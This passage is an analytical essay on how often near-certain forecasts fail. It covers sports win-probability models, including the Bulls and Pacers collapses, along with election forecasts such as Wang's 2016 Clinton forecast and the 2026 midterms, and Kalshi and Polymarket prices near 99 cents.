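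Accounts of a collapse usually quote the losing team's highest win probability. On 5 November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 late in the third quarter, and ESPN gave them a 96.9 percent chance of winning. They lost 118–112. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ask how often such collapses should happen if the forecasts are perfect.

Suppose a team starts with a chance $p_0$ of winning, and its forecast is perfectly calibrated and moves continuously. The chance $r$ that the forecast ever reaches a level $x$ at or above $p_0$ is then $p_0/x$. The average later value of a calibrated forecast equals its present value, because a forecaster who expected it to rise on average should already have raised it. A continuous forecast can't skip over $x$, and a winning team's forecast must reach $x$ on its way to 100 percent, so the forecast either reaches $x$ or falls to zero without reaching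 it. Its average value when one of these happens is $r \times x$, which must equal $p_0$.

A team at $x$ goes on to lose with probability $1-x$. The chance that the team reaches $x$ and then loses is therefore $p_0(1-x)/x$. The opponent starts at $1-p_0$, so the chance that it does the same is $(1-p_0)(1-x)/x$. Only one of them can lose, so the two chances add up, and the starting probabilities drop out:

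$$\frac{p_0(1-x)}{x} + \frac{(1-p_0)(1-x)}{x} = \frac{1-x}{x} = \frac{1}{x} - 1$$

By the formula, a team should reach a 99 percent win probability and then lose in 1 game in 99. That is about 12 of the 1,230 games in a full NBA regular season, or roughly one every two weeks. For the Bulls' 96.9 percent, the formula gives 3.2 percent of games, or about 40 a season.

The formula $1/x - 1$ holds only if $x$ is at or above the favourite's starting probability. If a favourite starts at 95 percent and $x$ is 90 percent, the favourite is above $x$ from the start, so all of its defeats count. Those defeats make up 5 percent of games. The underdog reaches 90 percent and then loses in another 0.6 percent, so the total is 5.6 percent. The formula would give 11.1 percent.

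The share of games in which a team loses after reaching 99 percent depends on how many games have a team at 99 percent, as well as on the miss rate. Suppose one game in five has a team at 99 percent at the start of the fourth quarter. One in a hundred of those teams will lose, or one game in 500. But nearly every game has a team that reaches 99 percent at some point before the end, so someone who watches whole games will see about five times as many losses from 99 percent, even though the miss rate is 1 percent in both cases.

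*Judging Win Probability Models* (Inpredictable, 2018) reports that ESPN gave the Atlanta Falcons a 99.7 percent chance of winning Super Bowl LI in 2017 when they led the New England Patriots 28–3. The Patriots won. The formula predicts that a team will reach 99.7 percent and still lose in 0.3 percent of games, or a little under one game per 272-game NFL regular season. The Falcons' loss became famous because it happened in the most watched game of the year.

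Real forecasts move in jumps rather than continuously. A forecast can skip past 99 percent, or a shot at the buzzer can take a team from 80 percent straight to victory. These jumps make collapses from 99 percent rarer than the formula implies. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and only a collapse rate above that limit is evidence against a model.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested ESPN's live win probabilities in 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 NBA games. They scored each game by the share of perfectly forecast games with the same starting odds that would have had a milder collapse. If ESPN's forecasts were perfect, at most 5 percent of games should score above 0.95. The share was 4.5 percent in the NFL and 6.3 percent in the NBA, where the excess of 1.3 points had a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 2.3. Games that share a team aren't independent, so the researchers resampled whole teams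 to calculate the interval.

NBA teams lost after their stated chance of winning passed 99 percent about one and a half times as often as the forecasts implied. These collapses occurred in about 1.1 percent of games. That is close to the ceiling of 1 percent, but the ceiling is too high here. Multiplying the 7,660 cases in which a team reached 99 percent by their average stated chance of losing gives about 61 expected collapses, or 0.7 percent of games. The excess agrees with the count of first forecasts at 99 percent.

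Some failures came from faulty data. In 16 NBA games and 4 NFL games, ESPN's published figures at some point gave the eventual loser a 100 percent chance of winning. Removing the 16 NBA games barely changed the NBA result. But in about one game in 500, the published figure reached 100 percent for the team that lost, which matters to anyone who takes a 99.9 percent forecast literally.

### Why the extremes are hard to estimate

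All the plays of a game share one result, which makes a model hard to fit as well as to test. In *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner measured the effect by inventing a game simple enough for its win probabilities to be calculated exactly. The ball moves one yard left or right with equal chance on each play, a team scores when the ball reaches its end of a four-yard field, and the game ends after 56 plays. They simulated 4,101 games, as many as in a real football dataset, fitted a popular machine-learning model to them and compared its estimates with the true probabilities.

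Brill and colleagues found that the win probability model was only as accurate as one fitted to plays with independent results from 2,291 games, 56 percent of the nominal number. The usual 90 percent confidence intervals for its estimates, which should contain the true probability nine times in ten, contained it only 60 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the method. Intervals wide enough to contain it as often as they should averaged 6.3 percentage points wide. Near 0 and 100 percent, the researchers had to stretch the intervals to the end of the scale because they would otherwise have missed the true value far too often. An estimate above 97.5 percent, for example, got an upper limit of 100.

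The shortage of data is worst for win probabilities near 100 percent, because losses are so rare. Suppose an analyst has 300 past games in which a team held a particular lead, and the true chance of losing from there is 0.5 percent. There is a 22 percent chance that none of the 300 teams lost, which would make the lead look completely safe, and a 19 percent chance that three or more lost, which would make the risk look at least twice as high as it is.

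The usual remedy is smoothing, which estimates each probability partly from neighbouring situations. Too little smoothing makes the forecasts erratic, and too much brings in situations that are not comparable. Beuoy suspects that Inpredictable's own model is too confident late in games. With 1 minute 13 seconds left in a 2017 game, the Houston Rockets had the ball and a three-point lead. Inpredictable put their chance of winning at 95.5 percent, and ESPN put it at 83 percent. After checking some past games, Beuoy thought the true figure was somewhere in between. Over the early part of that season, the two models had almost the same Brier score, 0.162 against 0.166, but this is weak evidence about which is better near certainty.

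Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. With nine minutes left in the Knicks' 2026 comeback against the Spurs, Inpredictable gave New York less than a 1 percent chance of winning (FlowingData, 2026), close to ESPN's 0.4 percent. But analysts fit such models to past games from the same league, so a change in how teams play can make them all wrong at once.

Models also go wrong when they treat each play as independent of the one before. Mishra tested the cricket model on 164 Indian Premier League matches from 2024 to 2026 and found it too confident at both ends of the scale. Teams chasing a difficult target won 29 percent of the time when the model gave them an 18 percent chance. The model's estimated chances for a single ball were almost exactly right, and the error came from streaks. A batter who scores on one ball is more likely than the model assumes to score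 on the next, and the effect lasts three to five balls. The same problem affects near-certain forecasts.

Streaks make final totals vary more, which means a larger $\sigma$ in Stern's formula. Raising $\sigma$ from 12 to 13 points triples the chance that the Spurs lose after leading by 20. When Mishra added realistic streaks to a simulation of the matches, the gap between forecasts and results shrank by 26 percent, so most of it remains unexplained.

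Scoring in cricket has also risen, from 1.34 runs a ball in the seasons Mishra used for fitting to 1.60 in the test seasons. Giving recent matches much more weight cut the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from about 16 percentage points to 13. But relying on recent matches leaves less data, with very few upsets in it. In the football simulation, halving the number of games to 2,050 left the equivalent of only 645 independent ones.

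### The Pacers' comebacks

The Indiana Pacers won four games in the 2025 NBA playoffs after models had given them almost no chance. NBC News Clone's *You're more likely to be struck by lightning than the Pacers were* (2025), a copy of an NBC News story, gives the following figures.

| Opponent | Deficit | Time left | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Bucks | 7 points | 39 seconds of overtime | 2.1% |
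| Cleveland Cavaliers | 7 points | 57 seconds | 4.1% |
| New York Knicks | 14 points | 2 min 51 s | 0.3% |
| Oklahoma City Thunder | 9 points | 2 min 52 s | 3.6% |

Other accounts give different figures. ESPN's *Art of the comeback* (2025) puts the Pacers' chances at 2.1 percent or less in all four games and at 0.9 percent in the New York game. For the moment when the Pacers trailed New York by 14, Sports Illustrated gives the Knicks a 99.7 percent chance of winning, while The Ringer's *The Indiana Pacers Refuse to Die* (2025) gives them 100 percent, followed by 99.9 percent a little over two minutes later. The figures may come from different models, and ESPN's 0.9 percent may refer to a different moment. All of them put the Knicks' chances above 99 percent, but a 0.9 percent chance of a comeback is three times a 0.3 percent chance, and a 0 percent chance would mean a comeback was impossible.

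The Ringer attributes the 100 percent figure partly to the lack of precedent. According to CBS Sports' *Knicks have benefited from highly improbable comebacks all playoffs* (2025), teams that led a playoff game by at least 14 points in the last 2 minutes 45 seconds had won all 994 times since 1997. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. Raw win-loss records can also make a comeback look less likely than it is. Before the Pacers' run, teams that trailed by seven or more in the last minute had won 1 game and lost 1,640, a win rate of 0.06 percent. But that count includes teams 25 points behind with ten seconds left, so a model that gave the Pacers 2 or 4 percent used more relevant information.

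ESPN offers two reasons why its model may underestimate comebacks. First, it built the model in 2017 from about seven earlier seasons, and teams have since played faster and taken more three-point shots, which makes leads less safe. Second, small errors matter more near certainty.

The first reason is plausible, but the regular-season data don't clearly support it. If the model had been getting steadily worse, most of the excess collapses should come from the latest seasons. But the NBA excess rose from 1.3 to 1.5 points whether Pipping-Gamón and Wyner left out the 2024 season or the 2018 season. The game may have changed mostly before 2018, in which case the model was out of date from the start.

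Multiplying the four chances in the table gives about 1 in 11 million, which is misleading because nobody chose these four games in advance. A fairer question is how often a team should win at least four games in which its chance of winning fell to 4.1 percent or lower. If teams are evenly matched and forecasts are perfect, the chance that a team's opponent reaches 95.9 percent and then loses is $0.5 \times 0.041/0.959$, or about 2.1 percent per game. The Pacers played 23 playoff games that year, so their chance of at least four such wins was about 1 in 750. Sixteen teams enter the playoffs each year, though most play far fewer games. Over the 29 playoffs from 1997 to 2025, the chance that some team would have a run like this is very roughly 8 percent.

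With ESPN's figure of 2.1 percent or less for all four games, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for the Pacers and less than 1 percent for any team since 1997, which is harder to attribute to hindsight. If comebacks were twice as common as the models implied, the chance of the Pacers' run, using the figures in the table, would rise from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 65. The run is some evidence that the models were overconfident, though people calculated its probability only because it was so unusual. The thousands of regular-season games are better evidence, and they suggest a milder fault.

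Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's two tests leave out playoff games, which may be different. ESPN reports that in the 2025 playoffs, teams scored 1.17 points per possession after a defensive rebound but only 1.07 after the opponent scored or lost the ball out of play. In the 2022 and 2023 playoffs, the gap was 0.01. When a good defensive play helps the next attack this much, teams score in longer streaks, build bigger leads and lose them more often. With roughly 80 playoff games a year, it would take about ten years to tell a 1 percent miss rate from a 2 percent one.

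## Election forecasts

Election forecasters can't learn from experience how often their 99 percent forecasts fail, because US presidential elections produce only one national winner every four years. An NBA season, by comparison, produces more than a thousand near-certain forecasts with known outcomes. Election forecasters have to calculate that failure rate from polls, and the result depends mostly on how wrong they think the polls could be.

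### From polls to a win probability

A forecaster first averages the polls to estimate the leading candidate's margin. The next step is to divide this lead by the standard deviation of the average's error, which measures how far results typically land from the polls. The normal distribution turns the ratio into a probability:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{lead}}{\text{error}}\right)$$

This is Stern's basketball formula, with polling error in place of the uncertainty about the remaining scoring. Suppose a candidate leads by 2.6 points. If the polling error has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the lead is 2.36 times the error, and the candidate has a 99 percent chance of winning. A standard deviation of 2 points gives 90 percent, and 5 points gives 70 percent. The same polls can therefore imply a 1 in 110 or a 3 in 10 chance of defeat, depending on the assumed error.

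Part of a poll's error comes from interviewing only a sample of voters. In a poll of 1,000 people, chance alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and averaging 25 such polls cuts this to 0.6. But polls also have shared errors, which averaging doesn't remove. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the total error of the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.1 points. Averaging 100 polls would only reduce it to 2.0.

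Natalie Jackson, who ran HuffPost's forecast in 2016, described the causes of such errors in an article for the Center for Politics. Pollsters can't reach some people, and they have to guess which of the others will vote. A poll's stated margin of error covers neither problem. Gelman and colleagues cite a study of US state polls that found errors about twice as large as the stated margin.

Forecasters who predict similar vote shares can give a candidate very different chances of winning. In September 2020, *The Economist* gave Joe Biden an 87 percent chance of winning the presidency, and FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site founded by Nate Silver, gave him 71 percent. Gelman and colleagues, some of whom worked on the *Economist* model, point out that the two forecasts of Biden's vote share were close. *The Economist* predicted about 54 percent, plus or minus 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight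 about 53 percent, plus or minus 3.

### The 2016 forecasts

Before the 2016 election, Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 percent chance of beating Donald Trump. HuffPost gave her 98 percent. FiveThirtyEight gave her 71 percent, while other forecasts ranged from 85 to 99 percent, according to IVN's *On Eve of Election Nate Silver Flinches* (2018).

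Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained the method in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* Wang's code took the median of each state's polls, turned it into a chance of winning the state, and combined all 56 contests for electoral votes into one distribution. Wang used this distribution to calculate the "Meta-Margin", the amount by which all the polls would have to move together to make the election a toss-up. It was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour.

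The last step depended on the likely error of the Meta-Margin, which Wang set at about half a point. Washington Monthly (2016) reported it as 0.8, which also appears in Wang's post, but only the smaller figure produces 99 percent. Wang also replaced the normal distribution with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives large errors more probability. The table applies both distributions to a lead of 2.6 points.

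| Assumed error (points) | Chance of winning, normal curve | Chance of winning, Wang's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 1.1 | 99.1% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 70% | 68% |

Wang had evidence that the polling error would be small. In the previous six presidential election years, Senate polls had missed by only about 0.6 points. Washington Monthly reported that the Meta-Margin had missed by 1.3, 1.2 and 2.3 points in 2004, 2008 and 2012. But each time the winner had done better than the polls, so Wang thought these misses might overstate the danger to a front-runner. To get near FiveThirtyEight's figure, Wang had to assume an error of 5 points, and knew of no precedent for polls being that wrong everywhere against the front-runner. Wang suspected that FiveThirtyEight's model had too many parameters, each of which added uncertainty and lowered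 the favourite's forecast chance of winning.

But six election years is a small sample. By the exact form of the rule of three, seeing no large polling miss in six elections is consistent with large misses occurring in up to 39 percent of elections.

Washington Monthly reported that Silver had objected on Twitter the day before Wang's post, saying that a figure of 98 or 99 percent was "not defensible based on the empirical evidence". Polls that are wrong in Ohio are likely to be wrong in the same direction in Pennsylvania, and Silver argued that a model whose author hadn't carefully tested this would be far too confident. Before the vote, after an exchange with a critic, Wang accepted that 1.1 points was a more reasonable error, which lowered Clinton's chance to 95 percent, but thought it improper to change the calculation so late.

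The day after Trump won, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that the estimate of the shared error had been too small by a factor of five, and that this explained why other sites' figures were lower than 99 percent. On Wang's curve, raising the error from 0.5 to 2.5 points would have given Clinton about an 81 percent chance of winning.

Wang later gave a somewhat different account in a letter to a *New York Times* reporter, published by the Princeton Election Consortium. Wang wrote that the script had set the shared error below one point since May 2016 and that he had neglected to revisit it. An error of two points, according to the letter, would have given Clinton a 68 percent chance of winning. The letter starts from a lead of 1.1 points and an original forecast of 93 percent, and Wang's curve gives about 69 percent for that lead with a two-point error. The table shows 86 percent for the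 same error because it uses the 2.6-point lead that Wang published before the election. With that lead, Clinton would still have been a strong favourite after the correction.

HuffPost's forecast went wrong in a similar way. It gave Clinton an 84 percent chance in early October and 98 percent by election day, even though some polls showed the race getting closer. Jackson had tied the model's uncertainty mainly to the number of days left, so it shrank as the vote approached. Jackson had also refused to add sources of error that seemed subjective, but later concluded that forecasters who insist on using only data will underestimate the error. Jackson came to think that marketing such probabilities to the public was at best a disservice.

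Clinton's defeat is weak evidence about any one forecaster, but it helps to compare two who disagreed. Trump's victory was 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's, so it is strong evidence for FiveThirtyEight's more cautious forecast over Wang's. It doesn't show that FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent for Clinton was right, since a forecast of 50 percent would have given Trump's victory an even higher probability.

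### States that miss together

Treating polling errors in different states as independent can make an upset look nearly impossible. Suppose a candidate trails by 2.5 points in each of five states and must win all of them. If the polling error in each state has a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate has a 20 percent chance in each. The chance of winning all five is about 1 in 3,000 if the errors are independent and 1 in 5 if they are identical. More realistically, the five states share part of the error, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the rest is local. The chance is then about 1 in 50, some 60 times the chance with independent errors.

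Wang estimated shared error from how much the Meta-Margin moved over the campaign, because it moves when polls in many states move together. But this method can't detect a bias that stays the same all year. In a letter, Wang compared such a bias to a scale that shows some weight when nothing is on it.

An early version of the *Economist*'s 2020 model had the same fault, giving Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and colleagues thought this was too high. They found some bugs and raised the correlation between states, among other changes. The revised figure was 98 percent, which doubled his stated chance of losing from 1 to 2 percent. Biden won the popular vote, but one result isn't enough to judge which figure was more accurate.

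Gelman and colleagues suspected that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 state forecasts had the opposite problem, underconfidence. In its model, Trump still had a 30 percent chance of losing the election if he won California, which implies that the correlations between states were too low. A forecaster with such low correlations has to widen the error in each state to get a sensible national range, which makes the state forecasts too uncertain.

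Later models include shared errors at several levels. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site run by G. Elliott Morris, simulates each congressional election 40,000 times. Each simulation draws one national error that affects every race, then separate errors for the House and Senate, regions, states, groups of similar districts and single races. Morris warns that a model with independent races would make a 40-seat swing look essentially impossible, although one happens about once a decade.

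To set the size of these errors, Morris ran the model on elections back to 2006 and recorded about 100,000 errors, one for each seat and week. Those errors come from only about ten elections, so the model uses a t-distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are elections. The choice of curve matters most near certainty. A lead 2.33 times the assumed error gives a 99 percent chance of winning on a normal curve, 98 percent on a t-curve with ten degrees of freedom and 95 percent on Wang's curve. Ten elections aren't enough to show which curve is right.

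### Safe seats and national races

Forecasters have a long record in congressional races, most of which are easy to call. The Cook Political Report, which rates races by how competitive they are, has forecast at least 10,374 elections since 1984, according to a count by Jasny, a former intern there. There were only 11 presidential elections from 1984 through 2024.

RotoValue's *Reviewing the FiveThirtyEight 2018 Election Forecasts* (2018) checked three versions of FiveThirtyEight's model against 506 House, Senate and governor's races. The Lite version relied on polls, Classic added data such as fundraising, and Deluxe added expert ratings.

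| Favourite's stated chance | Version | Races | Upsets expected | Upsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | Lite | 340 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Over 95% | Classic | 366 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Over 95% | Deluxe | 378 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 75–95% | Lite | 98 | 12.7 | 4 |
| 75–95% | Classic | 85 | 12.0 | 4 |
| 75–95% | Deluxe | 80 | 10.5 | 4 |

No forecasts in the highest-confidence bin missed, but that isn't much evidence of underconfidence. Even if the races were independent, an accurate model would have a 10 to 22 percent chance of no upsets, depending on the version of the model. The forecasts between 75 and 95 percent do look underconfident, since only about a third of the expected upsets happened.

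Gelman and colleagues cite FiveThirtyEight's review of its own political forecasts, in which events given a 20 percent chance happened 14 percent of the time and events given an 80 percent chance happened 88 percent of the time. The review covers hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but it counts each race once for every date it was forecast, and all the races took place in a handful of election years.

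One good year for the polls can also make a model look underconfident. The Deluxe version expected 29.9 upsets in 2018, and there were 17. RotoValue then moved two points of the vote from Democrats to Republicans in every race, which changes each margin by four points, and the number of upsets rose to 31. A polling miss of that size would have made the same forecasts look well calibrated.

Other models did about as well in 2018. Decision Desk HQ's *2018 Midterm Forecasting model analysis* (2018) reports that, excluding toss-ups, the Øptimus model got 400 House races right and three or four wrong. That is a miss rate of about 1 percent, though the model rated many of these races as only leaning toward one party.

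FiftyPlusOne's tests on past elections cover more years. Between 2016 and 2024, the model's favourite lost 83 of 2,129 House and Senate races. In all but eight of those losses, the favourite had less than a 65 percent chance, so at most eight favourites rated at 99 percent lost. Morris fitted the model for each year only to data from earlier years, but designed it knowing how all the elections had turned out, so its future record will probably be somewhat worse.

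Near-certain forecasts of national results are much rarer, and who wins is a poor measure of how accurate the polls were. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) reports that FiveThirtyEight and Wang each missed the two-party vote share by less than one point in 2016. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight missed by 1.75 points and *The Economist* by 2.1, which doubles to about 3.5 and 4.2 points in the margin between the candidates. FiveThirtyEight had given Biden an 89 percent chance, and he won despite the larger error because his lead was big enough. An error of that size against the front-runner would have erased the 2.6-point lead that Wang considered safe in 2016.

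The 2024 U.S. presidential race was too close for near-certain forecasts of the winner. FiveThirtyEight's model gave Trump about a 30 percent chance of winning the popular vote, and he won it.

Gelman and colleagues also list events that most models leave out. A candidate can die or leave the race, and officials can reject ballots or dispute a count, so the official result may differ from what voters intended. A 1 percent chance of a reversal from such causes would hardly matter to a 70 percent forecast, but it would double the stated chance of failure in a 99 percent forecast.

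### The 2026 midterms

On the morning of the November 2026 midterm elections, Morris gave Democrats a 99 in 100 chance of winning the House (Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). Morris argued that House polls had never missed by as much as Republicans needed. Silver described a Democratic House as "all but certain". Fisher noted in *US midterms 2026* (2026) that the forecasts and the prediction markets both drew on polls and past polling errors, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

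Democrats easily won the 2026 U.S. House election, with 255 to 260 seats won or projected two days later. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final chance of winning that each forecaster gave them. FiftyPlusOne gave them 98 percent, not 99. Silver's new site gave them 96 percent, *The Economist* and Split Ticket 92 to 93, VoteHub 89 and Decision Desk HQ 84. The betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi were at about 94.

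An election result gives much less evidence about which forecaster was better when the favorite wins than when the favorite loses. The Democratic win was only 1.17 times as probable under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Decision Desk HQ's, while the 2016 result was 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's. If the true chance of a Democratic win was 90 percent, FiftyPlusOne was overconfident, but the Democrats would still most likely have won.

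The results for single seats contain more information. Morris found that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts for individual races were the most accurate in the House and second to Silver's in the Senate. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that a *New York Times* comparison also ranked FiftyPlusOne first. Both accounts come from FiftyPlusOne itself. The rankings also don't show how often favourites given a 99 percent chance lost, and all the seats come from a single election.

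### How long a test would take

Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections it would take to show that forecasters have any skill. They compared a forecaster who picks the right winner 75 percent of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead and a 12.5 percent chance of being behind. The chance of being ahead reaches 95 percent after 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time would need 24 years, and one who is right 55 percent of the time would need 2,236 years.

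They also tested calibration by imagining that the favourite truly has an 89 percent chance in every election. An oracle who always says 89 percent would need 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of a rival who always says 85. By the same reasoning, the oracle would be ahead of a rival who always says 99 percent, with 95 percent probability, after 42 elections (168 years) under the logarithmic score and 81 elections (324 years) under the Brier score.

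State results help less than their number suggests, because forecasts for different states tend to be right or wrong together. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula equivalent to the design effect used for patients at the same clinic. If the correlation between results in the same election is 0.2, 51 contests carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and adding counties or districts could never raise that above five.

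The researchers then simulated thousands of years of elections, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. Using the Brier score on state results, they needed 21 elections to reliably distinguish that model from *The Economist*'s forecast and 14 to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. Using the average error in electoral votes, they needed more than 4,000 years of elections to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s forecast.

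Most of their assumptions make the test easier than it would be in practice. They assume that each forecaster's skill is fixed, that elections are independent, and that neither polling nor politics changes over the centuries. But counting only who won makes the coin-flip test harder. Andrew Gelman objected to that choice in the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*. Forecasters predict margins as well as winners, and the elections of 1984 and 1996 were plainly not coin flips. Gelman thinks it is already clear that good forecasts beat guessing.

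Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had started in 1980 and was right 85 percent of the time would reliably beat the coin-flipper only in 2028, and that beating a pundit who could spot the obvious elections would take even longer. Gelman answered that this comparison again scored only whether forecasters picked the winner. Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, added that a coin-flipper would get states as safe as Wyoming and Connecticut wrong, and suggested a tougher benchmark, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time.

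Gelman is more convincing in the argument about coin flips, because margins contain information that a list of winners leaves out. According to Wang's letter, the shared polling error in 2016 was about two points, four times what Wang had assumed. An error that large would have been a warning sign even if Clinton had narrowly won. Gelman says the data are good enough to reject forecasts like the 99 percent chance given to Clinton.

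Grimmer and colleagues are closer to the truth, however, about calibration at 99 percent. A few margins can show that an assumed error is far too small, but they can't show how often a very large miss occurs. Gelman and colleagues wrote similarly in 2020 that even a 95 percent range depends on assumptions about rare errors that past data can't directly check. Gelman also agrees that accuracy alone can't settle which of several reasonable forecasts is best.

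### What forecasters gain from extreme numbers

Gelman and colleagues describe several incentives for overconfidence, which have more influence when forecasters can't be judged by their past results. Readers want to know who will win, and confidence appeals to them, just as a mechanic who confidently names a fault keeps more customers than one who admits to being unsure. The penalty for failure can also be small. After the 2016 election, Wang appeared in the *New York Times* explaining the polls, and the cartoonist Scott Adams, who had given Trump a 98 percent chance of a landslide, boasted of reaching 100,000 Twitter followers.

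Wang also thought the exact figure mattered little because the Princeton site was meant to show activists where their work could make a difference. Wang wrote that the presidential race was "basically settled" whether the figure was 91 or 99 percent, so the advice either way was to work on Senate and House races instead. That advice was harmful if the true chance was nearer 70 percent. Jackson worries that overly certain forecasts may also keep some supporters of the favourite at home, and notes that about 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election.

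Other motives lead forecasters to avoid extreme probabilities. A bold forecast that fails can hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a bold success helps it. One of the four researchers in Gelman's group built a presidential forecast in 1992 and then stopped, partly because a single unlucky election could have made them look like fools. The group has also heard of news editors who don't want to "call the race" early, whatever the model's forecast. Silver has said that FiveThirtyEight makes "fairly conservative choices" about extreme outcomes, which fits its underconfident record. Morris wants FiftyPlusOne's forecasts to prepare the public for polling errors, so that people don't lose faith in polls altogether.

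Public rankings, by contrast, encourage more extreme forecasts. Whenever the favourite wins, the forecaster who gave it the highest probability gets the best score for that call, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. FiftyPlusOne's 98 percent therefore scored better than every lower forecast of House control in 2026, and 100 percent would have scored better still. If favourites win the next several elections, rankings based on control of Congress or the presidency will keep rewarding the most extreme forecasters until an upset like the one in 2016 reverses the order.

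## Prediction market prices near certainty

Traders on a prediction market back their forecasts with money. Two major exchanges are Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain. Both trade binary contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has an 80 percent chance expects a contract on it to pay 80 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 70 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects to profit by selling at that price. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance, and news reports then quote a price of 70 cents as a 70 percent chance.

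When one trader pays 99 cents for the Yes side of a contract, another pays 1 cent for the No side, and the winner receives the dollar. The miss rate of 99-cent contracts therefore equals the win rate of the 1-cent contracts on the other side.

Even in theory, the price need not equal the traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), a study of Kalshi, describes a result by the economist Charles Manski. It assumes that all traders have the same amount of money, care only about their average winnings and stake everything. At a price of 99 cents, 99 percent of the money must be on Yes, so 99 percent of the traders think the chance is above 99 percent and the rest think it is below 99 percent. If the majority are only just above 99 percent and the others think the event impossible, the average belief is 98.01 percent. If the majority are certain and the others are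 only just below 99 percent, the average is 99.99 percent. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price does equal the average belief.

Kalshi's price scale also limits how much confidence a price can express. Its contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a trader who is 99.2 percent sure and one who is 99.99 percent sure can both bid at most 99 cents. If the true probability is 99.99 percent, a 99-cent price overstates the chance that the event won't happen a hundredfold. Polymarket allows smaller price steps near 0 and 100 cents, so traders can bid 99.9 cents.

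### The record at both ends of the scale

Bürgi and colleagues collected the final trading prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts, along with prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before. Counting both sides of each contract, they had 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025, about two-thirds of them at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average. Contracts above 50 cents won slightly more often than their prices implied. This pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias, in which betting prices tend to be too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Researchers first documented it in horse racing.

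A 60 percent loss on a very low-priced contract can come from a small forecasting error, because the loss is a share of a very small price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, its price is off by two percentage points, and its buyers lose 40 percent of their stake on average. The opposite contract, priced at 95 cents, wins 97 percent of the time, so the same two-point error earns its buyers about 2 percent on average.

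The study's formal test can't measure the error at 99 cents. It fits a straight line to the gap between outcomes and prices, which implies a win rate of about 91.3 percent for 90-cent contracts but an impossible 100.6 percent for 99-cent contracts.

*The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (Becker, 2026), which analyzes 72.1 million Kalshi trades, reports that the win rate of contracts bought at 1 cent depends on whether the buyer proposed the trade. Takers, who accept an existing offer, won 0.43 percent of the time. Makers, who post an offer and wait, won 1.57 percent of the time.

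The 99-cent contracts that makers bought failed 0.43 percent of the time, and those that takers bought failed 1.57 percent of the time. Takers, who are in a hurry to buy, are apparently too sure at this price, while makers, who wait for a seller, get a better bet than the price suggests. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues collected, takers bought about 57 percent of the contracts at 10 cents or less. If the same was true of Becker's 1-cent trades, which are the other side of the 99-cent trades, the overall miss rate at 99 cents was about 0.9 percent, very close to the 1 percent that the price implies.

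Bürgi and colleagues find a larger bias on Kalshi than Becker does, probably because of several differences in method. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract at most once a day, so a market with a few hundred dollars of trading that day matters as much as one with millions. Becker counts trades, which gives most weight to the busiest markets, and those are mostly about sports. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used data from Becker's collection and classed two-thirds of the Kalshi trades as sports, where prices are close to calibrated except far in advance. Bürgi and colleagues have no sports category, and the "other" group, where sports would fall, holds less than a tenth of their prices.

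They also include the last trade before a market closes, which makes up about 30 percent of their prices. By then the outcome is often nearly known, and cheap contracts lose the most, even for makers. The economist Lionel Page found something similar in 2012 on an older exchange, InTrade, where prices for losing teams were too high in the last 15 minutes of a game. Page called this the Yogi Berra bias, after the baseball player who said "it ain't over till it's over".

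The way returns are averaged can even reverse the result. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied 561 million purchases on Polymarket. Contracts bought below 10 cents lost 19.3 percent of the money spent on them. They lost 6.3 percent when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 percent when contracts on the same event were grouped and each event counted equally. Returns were worst for events with many contracts and events that attracted the most spending on longshots.

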